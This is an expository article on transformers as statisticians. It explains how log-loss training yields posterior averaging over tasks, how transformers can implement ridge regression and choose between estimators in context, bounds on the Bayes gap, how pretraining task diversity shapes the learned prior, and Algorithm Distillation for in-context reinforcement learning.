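# Transformers as statisticians: learning statistical and decision procedures from interaction histories

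## Prediction from context as averaging over possible tasks

A model learns in context when it adapts to a new task using only the data in its input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the language model GPT-3. After a few lines that pair famous people with their nationalities, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that exercise. Much smaller models show the same ability when researchers train them on records of decisions, which list the action someone took, the reward, and what came next. Given a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, such a model can behave much like a statistician who keeps a running estimate of each rate and bets accordingly.

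Probability theory explains why one might expect this. Under a very common training objective, the best possible predictor averages over all the tasks that could have produced its input, weighting each by its probability given that input.

### Transformers and training tasks

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence and outputs a probability distribution over the next item. In a language model the items are words or pieces of words, and in a decision problem they are states, actions and rewards. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) describes the steps for the decision case. An embedding turns each state and each action-reward pair into a vector. Attention layers then add to every vector a weighted sum of information from its own and earlier positions, with weights that depend on how closely the vectors match. A small feed-forward network also transforms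 each vector separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score per action. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

The network therefore maps a history (the sequence of states, actions and outcomes so far) to a distribution over actions. Lin and colleagues define an algorithm as a function of this kind. A trained transformer and a textbook learning rule are both algorithms by this definition, so we can ask how much they differ.

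Each training example starts with a new task drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, such as payout rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. A rule called the context algorithm acts in that task and produces a history. The model must predict the example's label from this history, which is its only evidence about the task because the input doesn't identify it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, usually log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

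The model's weights no longer change after training. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) start a new task with an empty history, draw actions from the model's output, append the actions and their rewards to the history, and query the model again. The model adapts only through the computation that maps the longer history to a new distribution over actions.

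### Bandits, regret and exploration

The general setting for such problems is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor or a fixed number of steps keeps the total reward finite. A policy assigns each state a distribution over actions. Finding the best policy requires only computation if the transition rule and rewards are known, but becomes a statistical problem if they are unknown.

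A multi-armed bandit is the case with only one state. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. In each round, a gambler pulls one of several arms, each with an unknown but constant payoff rate, and sees only what that arm pays. The gambler wants to exploit the arm that has done best so far, but can learn about the other arms only by pulling them.

Regret measures how well a strategy handles this conflict. If r(a) is the mean payoff of arm a, r_best the highest mean payoff, and a_t the arm chosen in round t, then the regret over T rounds is

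Regret(T) = T × r_best − Σ_t r(a_t).

The regret formula uses mean rewards, so the amount a pull adds does not depend on the reward it happens to return. If two arms return 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.6 to the regret.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how a greedy rule, which always takes the arm with the highest estimated payoff, goes wrong. Suppose the gambler has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. The greedy rule will very probably stay with the 600-success arm forever. But five pulls are too few to estimate the third arm's payoff well, and it may well be the best arm. Occasionally exploring at random is not much better, because half of the exploratory pulls go to the 400-success arm, which is almost certainly inferior.

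Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules deal with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Chen and colleagues present, the gambler pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 log(T²/δ) / N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times the gambler has pulled arm a and δ is a small permitted failure probability. The bonus comes from a bound on how far an average of noisy payoffs can stray from its mean. With high probability the sum exceeds the arm's true mean, so the rule is optimistic but within statistical reason, and the optimism fades as pulls accumulate. Chen and colleagues, who credit the idea to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, prove for payoffs with standard Gaussian noise that the expected regret with A arms is at most 8√(AT log(T²/δ)). This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

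Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials, explores through randomness instead. The gambler keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible payoff rates given the history. In each round the gambler draws one plausible rate for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance of pulling each arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best one. For the three arms above, Russo and colleagues give these chances as roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the gambler sometimes tries the neglected third arm but almost never the second. In Markov decision processes the same procedure is called posterior sampling, and the agent draws a whole task from the posterior and acts optimally for that task. Unlike UCB, Thompson sampling needs a prior, a distribution over tasks before any data.

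### Why log loss leads to an average over tasks

Write τ for the task, h for the history and y for the label. Let p stand for the true probabilities in the process that generates training examples, and q(y | h) for the probability that a model gives to label y after history h. The expected log loss of the model is

L(q) = E[−log q(y | h)].

Begin by grouping the training examples by their history:

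L(q) = Σ_h p(h) Σ_y p(y | h) [−log q(y | h)].

The inner sum is the cross-entropy between the true label distribution after h and the model's distribution. Adding and subtracting log p(y | h) splits it in two:

Σ_y p(y | h) [−log q(y | h)] = H(p(· | h)) + KL(p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h)).

The entropy H does not depend on the model and measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the history and the whole training process. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL = Σ_y p(y | h) log [p(y | h) / q(y | h)], is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the loss is lowest exactly when q(y | h) = p(y | h) for every history that can occur in training.

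Tasks have played no part in the argument yet. They enter through the law of total probability, since each label arises within some task:

p(y | h) = Σ_τ p(τ | h) p(y | τ, h), where p(τ | h) ∝ p(τ) p(h | τ).

The ideal predictor averages the label distributions of all possible tasks, weighting each by the task's posterior probability. This is called posterior averaging. The prior p(τ) is how often the designer's task distribution produces task τ. The designer doesn't need to program Bayes' rule into the network or the training code, because the rule is already implicit in the conditional frequencies of the training data.

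This derivation had appeared in the meta-learning literature by 2019, in the DeepMind technical report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues). Meta-learning trains systems across tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) expresses the same result as an equality between the training loss and the expected KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction, plus a constant. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates it as a theorem about the unique minimiser.

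In decision data, the probability p(h | τ) of a history is a product of factors for the states, the rewards and the actions that the context algorithm chose. If the algorithm chose actions from the visible history alone, the action factors are the same in every task and cancel from the posterior. If it also used hidden information about the task, these factors do not cancel, and the actions are themselves evidence about the task.

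### Two arms, two tasks

A simple bandit problem illustrates the formula. There are two tasks, A and B, each with prior probability 0.5. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and arm 2 does so with probability 0.2. In task B, these probabilities are swapped. A player who does not know the task pulls arm 1 once and receives a reward of 1.

A payoff from arm 1 has probability 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B, so the posterior for A is

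(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The ideal prediction for the next payoff then averages the two tasks:

- arm 1 pays with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68;
- arm 2 pays with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Neither number is the payoff rate of any arm in any task. A model that considered only the more likely task and predicted 0.8 for arm 1 would have an expected log loss of 0.667, compared with 0.627 for a prediction of 0.68. The difference of 0.04 is the KL divergence in the derivation.

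A second pull of arm 1 changes the weights in the average. If the arm pays again, the posterior for A rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, and the prediction for arm 1 rises to about 0.76. If it fails, the two results cancel out and every prediction returns to 0.5.

### Outcomes, action labels and rewards

So far the label has been the next payoff, but the derivation holds for any label, and the choice of label determines what the trained model is useful for. Ortega and colleagues give separate training templates for predicting outcomes, imitating an expert's actions and maximising reward.

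A model trained on outcomes forecasts payoffs, so a separate rule must turn its forecasts, 0.68 for arm 1 and 0.32 for arm 2 in the example, into a choice of arm. Russo and colleagues warn against confusing Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payoff rate for each arm, with drawing a plausible next payoff. A rule that independently simulated one payoff per arm from the forecasts, picked the arm with the higher payoff, and broke ties with a coin flip would choose arm 1 with probability 0.68. Even after enough data to identify task A with certainty, this rule would choose arm 1 only 80% of the time, and its regret would keep growing by 0.12 per round.

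Now suppose the label is the best arm in the task, as in the training method of Lee and colleagues. The label is always arm 1 in task A and arm 2 in task B, so the posterior average is 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.2 for arm 2. Drawing an action from this distribution is Thompson sampling, because each arm is chosen with the posterior probability that it is best, even though exploration was not an explicit part of training. If the label is instead the action that a fixed learning algorithm such as UCB would take after the same history, the label distribution is the same in every task, so averaging leaves it unchanged and the ideal model reproduces that algorithm. Lin and colleagues cover both cases by stating that the ideal model imitates the conditional expectation of the labelling expert given the history.

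Training on total reward uses no labels or log loss, so the derivation above does not apply to it. Ideally, it produces the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the task distribution and so accounts for the value of what each action would reveal. In the two-arm example, the arms are equally informative because a success on arm 1 and a failure on arm 2 have the same probability and multiply the odds of task A by the same factor of four. Pulling arm 2 therefore offers no extra information, and after one success on arm 1 the Bayes-optimal policy pulls arm 1 with certainty. It earns 0.68 on average in the next round, whereas Thompson sampling earns 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. The two procedures can differ more when some arms reveal more than others. A Bayes-optimal policy may pull an arm purely for information even if that arm cannot be the best in any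 task, whereas Thompson sampling never pulls such an arm.

### The ideal minimiser and the trained network

The argument so far describes the function with the lowest possible expected loss among all functions of the history. A real transformer may not match that function, because it has finitely many weights, is trained on finitely many tasks, and may stop training well short of the minimum. Fan's version of the result requires unlimited training data and a model class rich enough to approximate the Bayesian predictor. Ortega and colleagues describe the assumption that training reaches the minimiser as very strong.

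The loss also weights each history by its frequency p(h). A network can therefore be badly wrong on rare histories while barely raising the average loss, and the objective does not constrain its predictions on histories that never occur in training.

Researchers can measure how close trained networks come to the exact Bayesian answer only on tasks where they can compute that answer. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, followed up the DeepMind report with prediction and bandit tasks of that kind. They found that the trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with the true Bayes estimator for a task distribution with only a few components, and finds that the difference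 between them is small relative to the regret of either. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers trained on sequences of length 20 match the exact Bayesian uncertainty almost perfectly up to that length, and the error grows gradually as the sequences extend to 30 and 50. These conditions are favorable, because the problems are small, the priors are known and the test data come from the training distribution.

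### Language models and hidden concepts

Language models seem to be a harder case, since their training documents aren't drawn from a list of tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning in language models as Bayesian inference. They model each pretraining document as generated by first drawing a hidden concept, such as "short biography". The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states that emit the words. The concept corresponds to the task, and the preceding text corresponds to the history. Xie and colleagues also assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Its prediction of how a prompt continues is then an average over concepts by definition, so they only have to prove that the average settles on the right concept.

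Proving this takes some work because prompts don't read like ordinary documents. A biography runs from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a prompt jumps from a nationality straight to another person's name. The proof compares each alternative concept θ with the true one. After n examples, the alternative's relative weight is exp(n × r_n(θ)), where r_n is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r_n tends to a negative number, the weight shrinks exponentially to zero. (In the two-arm bandit, each pull in task A lowers the log odds of task B by 0.83 on average.) Xie and colleagues show that r_n tends to a negative number whenever the information in each example that separates the concepts, a sum of KL divergences over its words, exceeds an error term for the unnatural joins between examples. Prediction error then approaches its optimum as the number of examples grows. Longer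 examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

To check this on real networks, the team built a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from five concepts, then trained transformers and LSTMs (an older recurrent architecture) on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept or when the transitions were random. The model also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from training. This is consistent with the training distribution acting as a prior, since a concept with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability.

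Other results from the same experiments fit less well. With a vocabulary of 50 words and 64 examples of 10 words each, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, and in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, a difference within the error margins. The LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of 96%. Prompts are rare under the pretraining distribution, so a model's average loss on ordinary documents is a poor guide to how it behaves on prompts, even if it may indicate how close the model is to the ideal elsewhere.

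The order of the examples also affected accuracy. For a 4-layer transformer, it varied by 10 to 40% across the 24 orderings of the same four examples. Some of this variation could occur even with an ideal predictor, because an exact predictor for Xie and colleagues' pretraining distribution would process the prompt as one continuous document, in which order carries information. Fan treats such effects as departures from the ideal because the exact posterior does not depend on the order of independent examples of one task, but that reasoning does not fully apply here.

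## Regression: choosing an estimator from the examples in the prompt

In linear regression, the ideal predictor has a formula, so researchers can compare a trained transformer with it directly. The history is a prompt with no actions. It contains N pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N) followed by a new input x_{N+1}, whose output the model must predict. Each input is a vector of d numbers, and each output is y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩ plus noise, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. The task is the coefficient vector w, which the model never sees. The examples are independent given w, so their order carries no information.

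Bai, Chen and colleagues introduced the comparison between transformers and statisticians in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), while working on this problem. Garg and colleagues (2022) had found that transformers trained on regression prompts predict about as well as standard estimators such as least squares. Bai and colleagues asked how a transformer could carry out such estimators, and how a single transformer could switch between them without instructions in the prompt. They limit the comparison to the choice of a method, which is all their results cover, since a statistician also draws inferences and quantifies uncertainty.

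### Ridge regression by gradient descent

Under squared error, the usual loss in regression, the ideal prediction is the posterior average of the output. Suppose the designer draws each coefficient of w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the noise is normal with variance σ². Apart from a constant, minus the log posterior of w is then

Σ_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)² / (2σ²) + d‖w‖² / 2,

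where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Multiplying by σ²/N gives

(1/2N) Σ_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)² + (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = dσ²/N.

This is the objective of ridge regression, which is least squares plus a penalty on large coefficients. The posterior is normal, so its mean is also its peak, and the coefficients that minimise the ridge objective give the Bayesian prediction.

One way to find the minimiser is gradient descent. It starts from w = 0 and repeats the step

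w_new = w − η [ (1/N) Σ_j (⟨w, x_j⟩ − y_j) x_j + λw ],

where η is a small step size. Bai and colleagues show that one attention layer can perform one such step. In their version of attention, each head adds to the vector h_i at position i the quantity

(1/N) Σ_j ReLU(⟨Qh_i, Kh_j⟩) Vh_j,

where Q, K and V are matrices of weights and ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector at each position holds the example (x_i, y_i), with 0 in place of the missing output, a constant 1, and a marker that separates the examples from the new input. It also has spare entries for the current estimate of w. The layer works as follows:

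1. Q selects the estimate w and the constant from position i, and K selects x_j and −y_j from position j. Their inner product is the prediction error ⟨w, x_j⟩ − y_j.
2. ReLU discards negative errors, so a second head computes the same error with its sign reversed. Because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), the two heads together recover the signed error.
3. V multiplies x_j by the step size and adds the result, with the appropriate sign, to the entries that hold w. Averaging over the examples gives the data part of the gradient step.
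4. A third head subtracts ηλw, the part due to the penalty.

In the first layer w is zero, so the update is η times the average of y_j x_j. Later layers correct this rough estimate using the errors it still makes on the examples. The last layer computes ⟨w, x_{N+1}⟩ and writes it into the empty output entry.

Gradient descent on this objective converges exponentially fast, so the construction needs only about 2κ log(C/ε) layers, with at most three heads each, to come within ε of the ridge prediction. Here C depends on the size of the inputs and coefficients, and the condition number κ is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest.

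The same approach covers other estimators. For the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients and so favours solutions with many zeros, the feed-forward layers handle the penalty. Logistic regression needs more attention heads, up to about 1/ε², because sums of ReLU functions only approximate its gradient. The small errors of successive layers only add up in these convex problems, but they can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the transformer runs gradient descent on a two-layer neural network, which is a non-convex problem.

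### Comparing estimators on held-out examples, or testing the data first

The best ridge penalty depends on the noise level, which the prompt does not include. With d = N = 20, the formula λ = dσ²/N gives 0.01 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 0.25 when it has standard deviation 0.5. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting ⟨w, x⟩ with right and wrong penalties, calculated from standard large-sample formulas for ridge regression with as many examples as dimensions. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

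| Penalty | Error at noise 0.1 | Error at noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

On noisy data, the small penalty does worse than ignoring the examples. A model given prompts at both noise levels therefore has to adapt its penalty to each prompt.

Bai and colleagues construct two mechanisms for this. In the one they call post-ICL validation (ICL is short for in-context learning), markers divide the examples into a training part and a validation part. The network fits K candidate estimators to the training part, using separate heads, and then computes each candidate's average loss on the validation part. Three layers suffice to compare the losses and output an average of the candidates whose validation loss is within a small margin γ of the lowest. If L is the true expected loss, f_k the k-th fitted predictor and f the one the network outputs, then

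L(f) ≤ min_k L(f_k) + max_k |validation loss of f_k − L(f_k)| + γ.

The output is therefore nearly as good as the best candidate if the validation part is large enough to estimate the losses well. For K ridge penalties, the whole network needs a number of attention heads proportional to K.

The other mechanism, pre-ICL testing, examines the data before fitting anything. The paper's example is choosing between classification, where every output is 0 or 1, and ordinary regression. A function ψ(y) equals 1 if y is exactly 0 or 1, falls linearly to 0 as y moves away from those values, and stays at 0 beyond a small distance. A single attention layer with six heads computes the exact average of ψ over the examples. If the average is 1, the network returns the logistic regression prediction. If the example outputs come from a distribution not concentrated around 0 and 1, it returns the least-squares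 prediction with high probability. Unlike validation, testing needs no held-out examples, but it requires a summary statistic that separates the cases.

### Mixed noise levels: the theorem and the experiment

Now suppose each prompt has one of K noise levels, drawn at random and not revealed. The exact Bayesian prediction is a weighted average of K ridge predictions, one for each noise level, and the weights are a complicated function of the examples. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer using the validation mechanism comes close without computing those weights. For large N and d, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3). This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it requires prompts eight times as long. The transformer approaches the optimum at each noise level separately as well as on average, and its number of layers is proportional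 to log N.

Under squared loss, a small excess loss also means that the network's predictions are close to the Bayesian ones on average. But the network in the proof follows ordinary frequentist practice: it tests several penalties and selects the one that works best on held-out data, without computing a posterior over noise levels. Near-Bayesian accuracy is therefore poor evidence about which computation a network performs.

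The team trained a GPT-2 model on prompts with d = 20 and noise of 0.1 or 0.5. At every prompt length up to 40 examples, the model nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty for each noise level. After 20 examples, it did better across the two noise levels than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Models trained on only one noise level were close to optimal at that level and clearly worse at the other. Similarly, a model trained on a mixture of regression and classification matched least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks after 40 examples.

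The team also trained 12-layer networks with the ReLU attention used in the proofs. Networks trained on one kind of problem at a time matched the best standard method on four of five problems. The exception was sparse regression with 3 nonzero coefficients out of 20 and 10 examples, where the network beat least squares but matched the Lasso only at some penalty values.

These experiments show that the trained networks adapt their predictions in ways the theory proves possible for a transformer. They do not show that the networks run a validation split or gradient descent, and Bai and colleagues leave the internal workings to future research. There is some reason to doubt that the networks use these procedures. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions and noise of 0.1, κ is several hundred, and the formula for the number of layers gives more than a thousand even for a rough answer. Fewer layers might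 be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a minimum, but a 12-layer network presumably uses a different method that needs fewer.

Other theorems show that if training finds the weights with the lowest average loss on n prompts, the excess loss on new prompts shrinks as 1/√n. In the mixed-noise case, this excess is about √(K³d² / (σ_min⁴ n)), ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ_min is the smallest noise level. For the GPT-2 experiment's values of K, d and σ_min, it falls below 1 only after about 32 million prompts.

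### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, October 2025, revised June 2026) bounds how far a trained model's prediction can be from the Bayesian prediction, without analyzing particular algorithms. Each training prompt comes from one of T task types, such as linear regression or regression on a set of nonlinear features. The designer draws a type, then a function f of that type, then p noisy examples of f.

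Let M be the model's prediction at a new input, B the posterior mean of f there, and f the true value. The error splits as f − M = (f − B) + (B − M). Once the prompt is fixed, B − M is a fixed number and f − B averages to zero, so the product of the two parts vanishes on average. What remains is

E(f − M)² = E(B − M)² + E(f − B)².

The term E(B − M)², called the Bayes gap, depends on the model, and better training can shrink it. The term E(f − B)², the posterior variance, is the same for every model and falls only when the prompt contains more examples. This decomposition is the squared-error counterpart of splitting log loss into a KL divergence and an entropy.

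In the two-arm bandit, after one success on arm 1, that arm's payoff rate has a posterior mean of 0.68 and a posterior variance of 0.0576. A model that predicts 0.8 has a Bayes gap of 0.12² = 0.0144, so its expected squared error is 0.0144 + 0.0576 = 0.072. More training could remove the Bayes gap, but only more pulls could reduce the remaining 0.0576.

For a model trained on N prompts of p examples each, the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

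m^(−2α/(d+1)) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. More features let the network approximate the Bayesian prediction more closely, but they also take more data to learn. The best compromise gives a bound of order (pN)^(−2α/(d+1+2α)) + 1/N. The first part depends on the total number of examples, so there longer prompts can stand in for more prompts. The 1/N part does not shrink with p, because however long a prompt is, it contains only one task.

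The rate depends heavily on the dimension. With α = 1 and five-dimensional inputs, the first part falls as the fourth root of pN, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. With 20-dimensional inputs, halving it takes almost 3,000 times as many.

The bound assumes that the functions and inputs are bounded, that the examples in a prompt are independent given f, and that training finds the lowest loss. It also assumes that the Bayesian prediction is stable, meaning that a small change to one of k examples changes the prediction by an amount that shrinks as 1/k.

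Wakayama and Suzuki's most restrictive assumption is uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight. One network turns each example into m features, the attention layer averages them, and a second network combines the average with the new input. They defend this choice by noting that the Bayesian prediction does not depend on the order of the examples, and they prove that averaging any model's predictions over all orderings never increases its risk. But equal weights exclude the gradient-descent construction above, where each example's attention weight depends on its prediction error. The bound also does not extend to standard softmax attention, whose weights depend on the prompt.

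To test whether standard attention follows the same pattern, they trained GPT-2 models on two types of five-dimensional regression for which the exact Bayesian prediction is computable. The Bayes gap generally fell as either N or p grew. A curve with the combined dependence on pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for a curve in N alone and 2% for one in p alone. The combined curve has one more free parameter, but that hardly explains such a large difference. They read the fit as support for the general trend, not for the exact exponents.

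Their bound on the posterior variance does not depend on the architecture. It holds if each example, on average, favours the true task type over every other type by at least a fixed amount of log-likelihood. The posterior variance is then at most the lowest worst-case error achievable when the type is known, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Xie and colleagues' argument for hidden concepts in language models has the same form.

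In an experiment with three types of regression and noise of 0.1, the model's mean squared error after one example was 19.2, compared with 18.0 for the exact Bayesian prediction and 4.1 for a Bayesian predictor given the type. After five examples, the three errors were 0.156, 0.109 and 0.013. The model's error stays near that of the exact Bayesian prediction, and most of the error from not knowing the type disappears quickly. At five examples, the exact Bayesian prediction still has about eight times the error of the predictor given the type, because even a rare mistake about the type causes a large error when the types differ this much.

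### When the pool of training tasks is finite

In Wakayama and Suzuki's theory, every training prompt uses a newly drawn function. If the prompts instead reuse a fixed pool of tasks, a transformer could learn either of two priors, the pool itself or the broader distribution it came from. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which one a transformer learns.

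They drew M coefficient vectors from a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions and trained on prompts of up to 16 examples, each generated from a random member of the pool. A Bayesian whose prior is the pool estimates w by the weighted average

Σ_i a_i w^(i), with a_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − ⟨w^(i), x_j⟩)² / (2σ²)),

where w^(i) is the i-th vector in the pool and the weights a_i sum to one. A Bayesian whose prior is the full normal distribution uses ridge regression. For every finite M, the pool average has the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression is the best predictor for new vectors from the same normal distribution.

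With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the trained transformers behaved like the pool Bayesian, predicting almost optimally on tasks from the pool and poorly on new ones. As the pool grew, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than the pool Bayesian's did.

The team then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts while keeping the pool fixed. With pools of up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the model closer to the pool Bayesian, as one would expect from more data about the same tasks. From 2^15 (32,768) tasks on, it moved the model closer to ridge regression instead. For a smaller transformer, the change came between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks.

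Above the threshold, the network does not reach the minimum of its training loss. It predicts somewhat less accurately than it could on the training pool, but almost optimally on tasks it has never seen. The term "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title applies only relative to the pool, since ridge regression is Bayesian under the broader prior.

Raventós and colleagues tested two simpler explanations, undertraining and imprecise memory of the pool, and found evidence against both. Training the small transformer for four times as many steps did not change its threshold. To test imprecise memory, they spread each task in the pool Bayesian into a normal distribution. Even at the width that worked best on new tasks, this predictor did worse on them than the transformer. They suggest that training is implicitly biased toward simpler solutions. Consistent with this, weight decay, an explicit penalty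 on large weights, lowered the threshold, though it also made predictions worse. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold. The threshold also rose with the dimension of the problem, from roughly 2^14 tasks at d = 8 to 2^16 at d = 32, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space.

### Both kinds of inference in one model

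More recent work suggests that a model can use more than one prior. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on pools in which three frequent tasks supplied 90% of the prompts and up to 1,024 rare tasks supplied the rest. They did this for six-dimensional regression, rolls of biased dice and Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. As the number of rare tasks grew, predictions shifted from those of a Bayesian whose prior covers only the training pool towards estimates made from the prompt alone, which in regression means ridge regression.

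Adding rare tasks also leaves fewer prompts for each, so the team varied the number of rare tasks and the number of prompts per task separately. When they kept the data per rare task fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the network or training it longer only delayed the shift. They conclude that scarce data per task causes the shift, not a lack of capacity to memorise the pool.

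They regard this as consistent with the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but the two studies differ on the effect of longer training, which matters for the choice of prior. In the 2023 experiments, longer training did not move the threshold, which suggests that a large pool yields the broad prior regardless of training length. If longer training delays the shift, however, the shift might be temporary. The newer experiments cannot settle which is right because they used much smaller pools and 30,000 training steps instead of 500,000.

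Yan and colleagues also computed a task vector for each frequent task, defined as the network's average internal state on long prompts from that task minus the average over all tasks. On prompts from known tasks, the internal state in the middle layers was close to a weighted average of the task vectors, plus a component for the current symbol or input. The weights tracked the tasks' exact posterior probabilities as the prompt grew. Replacing the weights with arbitrary ones moved the output towards the mixture of predictions given by the new weights, so the network uses these weights to make its predictions.

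On prompts from new tasks, the internal states of networks trained on large task pools were nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. In regression, removing the task-vector directions eliminated 84% of the benefit of context on the frequent tasks and left performance on new tasks unchanged. Removing a separate set of directions eliminated 85% of the benefit on new tasks and 3% on the frequent ones. Experiments with dice and Markov chains showed the same pattern. A single network can thus average over tasks that were frequent in training and use a largely separate computation to estimate an unfamiliar task from the prompt.

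This account requires that a short summary of the prompt be enough for prediction. It broke down for sequences with hidden nested brackets, where the network has to keep track of the whole earlier bracket string. Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in pretrained language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the weight on the correct one of three personas rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the prompt grew from 0 to 128 statements by that persona. For these larger models, there is no exact posterior to compare the weights with, and the team has not yet intervened on the models to test whether the weights affect their output.

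## Imitating a learning algorithm from records of its learning

In regression, the model is given the examples in its prompt and only has to predict. An agent in a bandit or a maze also chooses the actions that generate its data, so it needs a strategy for learning. One way to give a transformer such a strategy is to record an existing learning algorithm as it learns many tasks, then train the transformer to predict the algorithm's next action. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called Algorithm Distillation.

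### From learning histories to a model that learns

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a task and run a reinforcement learning algorithm on it from scratch until it finds a good policy. This source algorithm learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its own weights or estimates after each batch of experience.
2. Save the whole learning history, meaning every observation, action and reward from the first clumsy episode to the last. An episode is one attempt at the task, after which the environment resets.
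3. Repeat this for many tasks.
4. Cut random stretches of c steps out of the histories, and train a transformer with log loss to predict each action a_t from h_t, everything visible before it in the stretch.
5. Freeze the transformer and let it act in a new task, starting from an empty context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The context length c determines what the transformer learns. The source's policy hardly changes over a few steps, so a model with a short context can predict the next action by identifying the current policy and repeating it. Laskin and colleagues argue that this is why earlier transformers trained on recorded decisions could copy a policy but not improve it by trial and error. When the context covers several episodes, the policy improves within it, so the model has to infer from the earlier rewards how the policy is about to change in order to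 predict the last actions well. In a new task, the context fills with the model's own episodes. The model performs slightly better than it did in those episodes, and the improvement continues as the better episodes enter the context.

When the team varied c, learning first appeared at a context of about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four.

### Results in bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

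The simplest test was a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, with UCB as the source algorithm. In the other tests, the agent could find a hidden goal only through reward. In Dark Room, the agent knows its position on a 9 × 9 grid but not the goal's, and an episode lasts 20 steps. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent sees only images of a three-dimensional pool and must find a submerged platform.

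The team recorded 2,000 histories of A3C in the grid rooms and 4,000 histories of DQN in Watermaze. A3C adjusts a policy by gradient steps and ran with 100 parallel copies of the agent. DQN learns the value of each action and ran with 16.

The distilled model was compared with two others. Expert distillation uses the same network and context length but trains only on records of a fully trained source. RL² trains a network directly on reward over several episodes. Because RL² can interact with the environment during training, its performance after a billion steps served as an approximate upper limit. The distilled model matched RL² in the grid rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert distillation mostly failed to learn. An expert's records never include a search for the goal, so a model that has to search soon reaches a situation absent from its training data.

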